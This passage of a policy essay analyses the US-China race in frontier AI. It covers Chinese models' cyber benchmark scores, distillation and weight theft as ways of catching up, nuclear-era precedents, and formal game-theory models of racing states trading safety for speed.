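Government testers were more restrained. The British AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed American models from four to seven months earlier. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models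 by a wide margin*.

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and published its own comparison with Mythos 5, a later version of Anthropic's model. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* gives these results, which nobody had independently verified at the time:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
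| Turning known flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

By its own account, the company had matched Mythos at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them, and the gap in completed tasks grew with more time. A follower that fears attack can gain a good deal of protection by finding and fixing its own flaws, but it needs working attacks to threaten the leader in return. If the figures are right, China was closer to defending itself against a model like Mythos than to having the deterrent that Zhou wanted.

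GLM-5.3 also shows that a follower can take a different route. Anthropic had said that some of Mythos' cyber skills emerged from general improvements, without deliberate training. Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and trained it further on longer and more varied tasks. This training was quick enough to fit between April and August, although the company may have planned it before Mythos appeared. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai also said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. This is some evidence that a follower in a hurry can still pause briefly for safety.

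### What China is trying to achieve

The Chinese response to Mythos could be part of a race to superintelligence or an attempt to avoid falling dangerously behind in one field, and American policy depends heavily on which it is.

Some of the evidence for a race comes from the laboratories. Tang told Z.ai's employees in July that the company would spend two years on the "Touch High Project", which aims to build AI systems that can improve themselves. Such self-improvement is the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. Z.ai and other Chinese companies say openly that they are pursuing AGI. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has said that AI will determine whether his country can compete globally. When American executives called for a slowdown in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the call as "fearmongering" meant to hold back a rival.

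Much of the Chinese government's behavior fits a different aim. It has promoted open models abroad, offered technology and training to developing countries and helped to launch a cooperation group with 29 members. Giving the technology away would be odd if the government expected a monopoly on it to settle its rivalry with America. However, Reuters reported in July that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the best models. Researchers at Chinese laboratories told the Wall Street Journal that they trail the Americans by months or more, and some regard an existential threat from AI as remote. Even Zhou asked for parity with what America had. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that the American government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports.

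Most of this evidence does not show whether a follower wants parity or supremacy, because in either case it would buy chips, hire researchers and copy the leader while it was behind. The difference would show once the follower caught up and either continued at full speed or slowed down. Before then, the strongest sign that it wanted supremacy would be a government moving chips from commercial products into a single closed program. Tang's project is a company's plan, and Z.ai also promised to spend billions of dollars on understanding how AI makes decisions. On the public record, wide use of AI and parity describe the Chinese government's aims better than a race to superintelligence does, but at least one major laboratory has started work that could lead to superintelligence.

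Rendall and colleagues quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who goes further and concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues think some of those actors probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. They compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from a contest exaggerated foreign dangers. Anthropic has urged Washington to keep advanced chips from China, and it competes with the companies those chips would supply. That interest is a reason to check such claims, though they may still be true. Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion about the government still looks sound, but Tang's announcement makes it harder to treat Chinese interest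 in superintelligence as an American invention.

The more practical danger is that the story of a race could become true. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that America is racing against it. Mythos gave Chinese officials a concrete reason to believe this, even though the American government had blacklisted the company that made it.

### Why a measured lead does not reassure Washington

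People in Washington keep describing China as about to win, although measurements give American officials little cause for alarm. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, notes that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. She adds that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, shows China nowhere close to catching up. Qian calls this more a problem of psychology than of capability.

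Qian starts from an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He wants the leading companies to pace their progress, but thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so they should make that lead as large as possible. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say they would accept a slower pace once America was further ahead. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

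Qian thinks people point to a "but China" bundle of six areas in which China seems to be winning. Three of them, talent, electricity and data, go into making AI. The other three come after the models exist, and they are commercialization, the use of open models and the spread of AI through the economy. She thinks most of these areas matter little for frontier capability and that the claims about them are often wrong.

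Qian argues that people overestimate China's advantages in AI when they mistake a government plan for an achievement, a resource for a capability, or one striking case for the whole country. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't train a model without advanced chips, which China lacks. Some famous researchers have returned to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so laboratories in both countries train their models mostly on the same Western internet.

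Her argument is strong against the claim that China has already caught up. When Michael Kuiken proposed an American crash program, he raised a different worry, that China might surprise the United States. Her argument answers this less well, because a benchmark of public models does not cover secret ones. The chip shortage is a better answer, since a secret program would need chips too. A lead of several months in general ability also does not mean an equal lead in every dangerous skill. If Z.ai's figures are right, a follower can catch up at finding software flaws while remaining behind in other skills.

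Qian and Ó hÉigeartaigh both think Washington overestimates the threat, but their explanations imply different remedies. If the cause is lobbying, officials need advice from people with nothing to gain from a race. If it is anxiety, more measurements will not help until officials say in advance how large a lead would be enough. President Trump has shown no sign of setting such a threshold. Asked in July about new controls on AI, he said he did not want to restrict American companies so much that they came in second to China, and his spokeswoman said the administration was working to "widen the gap" with the rest of the world. A Chinese official who already regards Mythos as a weapon would see that goal as a reason to speed up.

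## How fast rivals can reproduce the capability

The more of the leader's work a follower can use, the faster it catches up. Instead of relying only on its own research, it can read what the leader publishes, hire the leader's staff, train its models on the answers of the leader's models, or steal the finished system. None of these methods supplies the chips it needs to train and run AI on a large scale.

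### What each route saves

Working alone is usually the slowest way to reproduce the capability. The follower has to run its own failed experiments, although it knows from the leader's success that some method works, and it starts with newer chips and software than the leader did. Testing an idea in AI usually means training a model with it, so a country with a tenth of the leader's chips can test far fewer ideas, however good its researchers are.

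Published research is free to use and can save rivals years of work. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, and any laboratory could then build one. Companies have since become more careful about what they publish. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. A government that had built a decisive capability would presumably publish nothing about it, though rivals could still use the published research behind it.

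People who change jobs bring knowledge that no paper contains, such as which experiments failed and how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months. For example, Liang Mong-song, a former senior engineer at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, joined SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in 2017. Two years later SMIC was mass-producing a more advanced generation of chips. But hiring him didn't give SMIC the Dutch lithography machines that TSMC uses for its best chips, and SMIC has not been able to buy them.

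Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The follower sends the leader's model many questions, records the answers and any reasoning it can see, and trains its own model to produce similar output. This spares it some of the work of finding good examples and some of the trial and error of teaching a model to reason. But the follower must already have a capable model to improve, and it learns nothing directly from a system the leader keeps to itself.

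A rival saves the most time by stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. When Meta gave researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in 2023, somebody posted them online within about a week. A thief gets the capability at once, but only the version it stole. It still has to learn how to build the next version, and it needs chips to run the model. If the leader's system does the work of a hundred thousand engineers, a thief with a tenth of the computing power gets the work of about ten thousand.

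A follower can train a model that matches the leader's with much less compute. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, though Epoch labels this figure speculative. Less than six months later, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's general index with about an eleventh of the calculations. Some of that reduction probably came from copying and some from methods that had improved for everyone. But a country would still need a large supply of chips to run millions of copies of a model or to start an intelligence explosion of its own.

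### How long it took to copy the bomb

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case of states reproducing a decisive weapon. The United States tested its first fission bomb in July 1945 and its first thermonuclear device, the basis of the hydrogen bomb, in November 1952. This is how long the next four states took:

| State | First fission test | Years after the US | First thermonuclear test | Years after the US | Espionage and outside help |
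|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 | November 1955 | 3.1 | Spies supplied the design of the first bomb, but the early hydrogen bomb ideas they passed on did not work |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7.2 | November 1957 | 5.0 | British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war |
| France | February 1960 | 14.6 | August 1968 | 15.8 | Mostly its own work |
| China | October 1964 | 19.2 | June 1967 | 14.6 | Soviet training and equipment until 1960 |

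The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one the Americans dropped on Nagasaki. The historian David Holloway estimated that without spies the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, so espionage saved it two or three years. Spies could not supply uranium, but Soviet teams found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in defeated Germany, and Kurchatov reportedly said this had saved about a year.

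The long gaps for France and China partly reflect late starts, since neither government committed to building a bomb until the mid-1950s. A state that starts late may still move quickly. China tested a hydrogen bomb 32 months after its first fission bomb, while the United States took more than seven years.

American officials expected the Soviet Union to take longer to build a bomb than it did. Groves spoke of up to 20 years, partly because he thought the Allies controlled most of the world's good uranium. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who advised the government on science, had warned the secretary of war in 1944 that a rival might need only three or four years, which was about right. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. In August 1964, American intelligence analysts thought China probably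 wouldn't test a bomb before the end of the year, because they doubted it had enough plutonium. China tested a uranium bomb that October.

Intelligence agencies sometimes overestimate their rivals. American estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s, for example, were far too high. But in both of the nuclear cases above, officials misjudged how much of the scarce material their rival had. The corresponding mistake in AI would be to miscount a rival's chips.

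### The September advisory on distillation

The American government's most detailed account of how Chinese companies copy American models is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory issued on 8 September 2026 by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly sent millions of requests, many through gray-market resellers that hid where the traffic came from.

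DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion distilled tokens would equal less than 0.1 percent of that total. It is therefore hard to take literally the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. A small amount of well-chosen reasoning can improve a model a great deal, which is why the companies distill, but they first had to train the underlying models on their own chips. The agencies make a stronger point about money, objecting that DeepSeek's much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

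The advisory's list of distilled models also can't be right as printed. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 the agencies believed Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning. Being able to learn from these American models, which were on general sale, may help explain how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 so soon after Mythos. Withholding the best system therefore slows distillation but doesn't stop it if the leader keeps selling models that are nearly as good.

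Beijing called the accusations unfounded and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Many companies do use it, including Elon Musk's xAI. Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026). The narrower American complaint concerns unauthorized access and the extraction of restricted capabilities.

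Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months distillation saves. The agencies describe "significantly shorter" development timelines, but their summary gives no figure. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that foreign companies could use distillation to release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Whether the foreign models really match depends on how evaluators test them.

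### How far behind Chinese models are

Most evaluators compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies offer only through their own services. This comparison is a rough guide to China's position because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models.

Epoch AI compares scores on its general index, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a test in which models reason about photographs of IKEA furniture. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering. AISI measured cyber skills. Their results, and the lag implied by the tests that DeepSeek chose for itself, differ widely:

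| Evaluator | Models | Tests | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight, 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight, since January 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight, 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields, some tests unpublished | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Tests chosen by DeepSeek | about 2 months |
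| AISI | Open-weight, January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |

The choice of tests alone changed DeepSeek's measured lag from two months to eight. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a well-known mathematics exam, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can prepare for public tests and may unintentionally train on the questions.

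*How far behind are open models* found a similar pattern across many models, with public tests understating the lag of open models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests might exaggerate the lag, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting services, which may make the models perform worse.

It is also unclear whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a gap that has widened slightly since October 2025, while the gap AISI measures in cyber skills has narrowed. AISI also warns that its figure cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the recent jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in cyber skills.

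Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, is an early test of how fast rivals can reproduce a capability. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which few models from any country had done. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in a part of Google's Chrome browser. The leading models were able to run code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 of the flaws, while K3 did so on none.

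K3 looked much closer on general rankings, placing third in the world in July. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that America's lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, whose owner, Alibaba, makes another of the new models. By September, K3 had fallen to ninth as newer models came out, The Korea Times reported. A follower's new model is first compared with rivals that may already be months old, so its lag looks smallest at release.

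### Why a secret program could be closer or further away

These measurements cover models that companies have released or let outsiders test. A government might pool the chips and researchers of several companies and publish nothing. Chinese developers now split a limited supply of chips, so a joint program could train a larger model than any one of them can. American analysts who followed only the public models would then underestimate China, much as their predecessors did in 1964 when they looked for plutonium.

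Secrecy by the leader would slow its rivals. Chinese companies trail by only months partly because they can read American papers and query American models. If the leader built a decisive system in a closed program, followers would lose much of that help, and comparing public models would understate how far behind they were. The leader's unreleased systems may also be further ahead than its products.

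Even an accurate benchmark score measures only what one copy of a model can do on a fixed budget. A state's capability also depends on how many copies it can run. A follower that matched the leader on every benchmark but had a tenth of the computing power would do far less weapons research or code-breaking in a month.

A benchmark lag also measures the American lead, not how long DeepSeek would take to match today's best American model if the Americans stopped advancing.

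### From a lead to a catch-up time

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper on how long rivals could sustain a pause in AI development, calculates the catch-up time with this equation:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, meaning everything the follower learns from the leader. Its rate, δ, is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, which Gan sets at about 0.106. If the leader made no further progress and the follower did no research of its own, diffusion would halve the gap in ln 2 / 0.106, or about 6.5 months. It would halve the remaining gap every 6.5 months after that, but never close it completely.

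Suppose the leader halts when the follower is six months behind, a gap we can set at 100 points. With Gan's inputs, the follower at first gains about 10.6 points a month from diffusion and 2.4 from its own research. After nine months the gap is about 18 points, so diffusion adds less than two points a month. The follower's own research now adds about 4.5, because the follower has more computing power and better models to help. Catching up takes 12 months, twice the original lead, because diffusion slows as there is less left to copy.

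Under Gan's assumptions, a follower with the leader's compute would need 4.4 months to repeat the leader's last six months of work, even with no diffusion. The follower would be faster because it would have more compute than the leader had when it did that work. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity, because of diminishing returns, doubles every twelve.

In Gan's model, a leader can also slow down rather than stop, and it stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research would at the same level of capability, about 13% of the leader's full speed. Its lead and the time the follower needs to catch up would still shrink.

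Restricting either source of progress gives the leader some extra time. Halving diffusion would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5. Because the cuts differ in size, these results don't show which source matters more. In a simplified version of the model, a 10% cut to either source adds about 0.6 months.

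The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. Gan chose δ and the speed of the follower's own research to make the model reproduce them, and estimated none of these quantities from the progress of real countries. The 12 months is therefore an assumption of the model. The measured lags make a six-month lead plausible, but nobody has measured a catch-up time, because no leader has halted.

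The split between copying and research is just as uncertain. In the simplified version, if the catch-up time is 12 months and the lead is four months, copying must account for 94% of the follower's progress. If the lead is eight months, copying must account for 58%.

The equation also makes copying look easier than it is. The diffusion term does not depend on the follower's compute, so even a country with no chips would close a tenth of the gap every month. In practice, a follower needs chips to distill a model or try out a published method, and a shortage would slow both sources of progress. The equation could also underestimate a follower's speed, because Gan treats diffusion as a steady flow, while a follower that stole the weights would close the gap in capability at once.

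## Why racing states cut safety work: the formal models

A leading state that expects a rival to match it within a year must decide how much of that year to spend on safety. Testing a system takes researchers and chips that could go into the next one, and finding a fault may delay the state by months. An accident could hurt the leading state as badly as anyone, but it may still skip the tests because it fears losing the race.

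The builders of the first atomic bomb faced a decision of this kind. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reports that the physicists stayed worried until the 1945 test, which they carried out anyway. Economists and political scientists have since modeled such decisions as games with exact rules.

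### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work on AI races starts from. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

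A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity, e, measures how much a team dislikes a rival's victory. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the winner's expected payoff as s and each loser's as (1 − e)s, where s is the winner's safety.

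Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by being less careful, with a safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth slightly less than s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ

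which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can, because a disaster would cost it the prize, but above Δ/e the follower would overtake it. So it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e. This is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.4, and the race has a 60% chance of ending in disaster. The follower could win only with a safety level below 0.2, and winning that way would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Losing is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it lets the leader win. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.6, the follower could have won with a level just under 0.4, which would be worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get by losing.

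With the same margin and e = 1, the leader chooses s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader is as capable as before and still wins. It takes the extra risk only because the follower, which now gets nothing if it loses, would take almost any risk to stop it.

The formula also describes the best case. If a tie counts as a win for the leader, the race with e = 0.5 has other stable outcomes, such as one with the leader's safety at 0.3 and the follower's at 0.1. The leader would lose if it were any more careful, and the follower would rather lose than take the extra risk needed to win. A follower that takes more risk than it needs to can therefore hold the leader's safety at any level down to 0.2.

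Anything that makes losing less painful should make the leader safer. Bova and colleagues study what happens if every racer promises to give away part of the prize. If they all value the gifts as highly as victory, promising half the prize cuts effective enmity from 1 to 0.5, which would double the leader's safety in the example from 0.2 to 0.4. Bova and colleagues had companies in mind, and they acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise. Aschenbrenner's plan to share the benefits of superintelligence has the same weakness. He would also make the offer only once America was clearly winning, which may be too late to affect how carefully either side works.

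### More racers and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger of a race before anyone knows who is ahead. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skipping safety. If μ is small, a team can win by taking risks. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
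|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team's recklessness matters only if that team wins, and with five teams it probably won't, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. The exception is a race in which skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and they are less likely to win against many rivals.

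In this model, teams are safest when they know neither their own position in the race nor their rivals'. They then prepare for an average race, whereas a leader that knows its rival is almost level has little room to work on safety without being overtaken. But the bottom row shows that it can be safer for every team to know all the positions than for each to know only its own.

No government could choose to be ignorant of its own abilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to being that ignorant, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Once one state has built a decisive system, it knows how hard the task was, and its rivals soon have a much better idea.

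According to Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) shows that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources toward speed. In Gan's own model, adding companies also raises the total risk, even in cases where each company slows down a little.

Rendall and colleagues give a reason to worry about the number of governments in a race, even if none of them wants to cut corners. Careful governments will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may decide the outcome. If each government independently has a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 19% with two governments and 41% with five.

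### States that can wait

In Armstrong's model each team makes a single choice, but a state can hold back a risky system while it learns more, and Stafford and colleagues include this option. In their model, two states gain knowledge by chance over time. In each period, a state can deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it with no risk of disaster.

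In the model, safety research can backfire. In an example with enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their strongest version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the less advanced state can be content to wait, and above 20% the more advanced state can be too. A discovery that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely, because both states would start deploying a technology they had held back. Beyond a certain point, further improvements do reduce the danger. Hostile states reach that point sooner because they were already willing to take the risk, so safer technology changes their behavior less.

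Stafford and colleagues also find that a shrinking lead can make the race safer, which never happens in Armstrong's two-team formula. A follower that is far behind, or that could tolerate losing, leaves the risky technology alone until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. But a hostile follower that is only a little behind gambles on a system it doesn't fully understand, and the leader may take more risks in response. In that case, the danger falls when the follower catches up, because it can then compete without gambling. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to take safety risks to match a new American weapon, but Russia might.

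By this reasoning, China's measured position a few months behind the United States could be dangerous if the two countries became hostile enough. Nobody knows how to measure e for a real government, so the model can't be used to estimate how hostile they would have to be. The paper is also a preliminary draft. Its results describe the safest stable outcome in each situation, so real states could do worse.

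Letting states know each other's capabilities can be less harmful than Armstrong's model implies. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, vary how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of victory. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart, but drastically cut safety to win if they are close. In this model, the race is safer when states have this information than when each knows only its own capabilities, unless the race is highly decisive.

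In Armstrong's model, even a slightly higher score wins everything, which helps explain why openness so often looks dangerous there. In most rivalries, a small technical lead decides very little, and knowing the rival's position should lower the risk. For example, the Americans raced to build the atomic bomb partly because they overestimated Germany, and better information would have shown them that they had time. But a government that expects a few months' lead in AI to decide everything is closer to Armstrong's case, and it might react badly to news that its rival is just behind.

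### When the danger is high enough to slow the race

Greater danger can also make racers more careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies in a race with no finish line. Each company chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, whatever the companies do. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

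When this risk is low, the companies race. When it is high, the only stable outcome is restraint, in which the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety knowledge can handle, then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. The follower can meanwhile go at full speed, because it adds no danger until it passes the leader. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

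In a simplified case, suppose that two companies would each increase their profits by 10% a year if both raced, that safety work advances half as fast as they do when racing, and that the yearly risk of disaster is constant once they outpace it. Keeping pace with safety work would halve their profit growth to 5% a year. Both companies are then better off if both hold back than if both race, provided the risk is above 5% a year. The risk must be at least this high for restraint to hold, because each company also has to resist pulling ahead alone.

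Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain, although a race can still be stable when safety advances almost at full speed. Restraint is harder if the companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Information therefore has a different effect here than in Armstrong's model. News that a rival is close may frighten a state into racing, but proof that the rival has slowed down lets the state slow down too.

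Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, also find that the level of risk determines whether there is a dilemma. Players in their model copy the strategies that do best. In a short race for a large prize, reckless players work v times as fast as careful ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything they have gained. Players earn more when everyone is reckless than when everyone is careful if v(1 − p) > 1. With v = 1.5, this is true for any risk below 33%.

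Recklessness still spreads when the chance of disaster is above 33%, because a reckless player takes the whole prize from a careful one. It stops being an advantage only at about 78%. Between those two figures, everyone would be better off being careful, but the players end up reckless. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in this middle range and does harm below it. The lower limit is hard to accept for superintelligence. It would leave recklessness unregulated at almost a one in three chance of disaster because it counts only the racers' own gains, and a loss of control could kill people who had no part in the race.

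Gan tries to separate the motives behind racing. In his example, three companies each want to beat the others, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. They take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule held them all to the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. Requiring each company to use 25% of its compute for safety, instead of 5%, would lower the chance only to 54%, because they would still be racing.

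Gan concludes that the desire to win explains most of the difference, but he partly built this result into the example. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies would put half their compute into research, and then adjusted how much an earlier finish improves a company's odds of winning until the model produced that behavior. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the desire to win explains less of the difference. The example still shows why a government that funds safety work without slowing the race might be disappointed.

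### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Two simpler games often stand in for these models in policy debates. The table ranks the four possible outcomes for one state, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 1 | 1 |

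In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both states therefore race and each gets a payoff of 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. A promise to hold back is worthless unless something punishes the state that breaks it. In the trust dilemma, each state would rather hold back if its rival does the same, and it races only because it fears its rival will race.

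A trust dilemma can still end in a race. If we treat the ranks as numerical payoffs, a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q expects 4q + (1 − q) from holding back and 3q + 2(1 − q) from racing. It should hold back only if q is above one half. If being left behind were worth −5 instead of 1, it would need to be more than 87.5% sure that its rival would hold back. A government that thinks defeat would be permanent will therefore demand strong evidence that its rival has stopped, even if it prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome.

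Which game applies depends on whether a government prefers racing alone to mutual restraint. Suppose it values mutual restraint at 70, an unchallenged victory at 100 and a disaster at 0. If racing alone carries a probability d of disaster, its expected value is 100(1 − d). The government therefore prefers to race alone when d is below 30%, which is a prisoner's dilemma, and prefers mutual restraint when d is above 30%, which is a trust dilemma. These values are invented. Two governments that agreed on every fact about the technology could still be playing different games if one wanted victory more.

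The middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model resembles a trust dilemma, because the companies hold back or race depending on what they expect of each other. Stafford and colleagues similarly calculated that, when the temptation to take risks was moderate, states in their model would hold back only if they expected their rival to do so.

### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma. They start from the beliefs that would make a government race, namely that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. If those beliefs are right, a state that sees itself losing has a strong reason to attack its rival's program before it succeeds. Racing also makes loss of control more likely. And if America won, the few people in charge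 of the system could escape voters' control, undermining the democracy that America had raced to protect. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race defeats its own purpose and that states would do better to cooperate.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. They claim only that states might become quick to fire in a crisis because they fear superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence. They are also less sure that a rival would attack, because political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because the likely target has nuclear weapons. Their argument relies more on loss of control, since that would harm the winner too.

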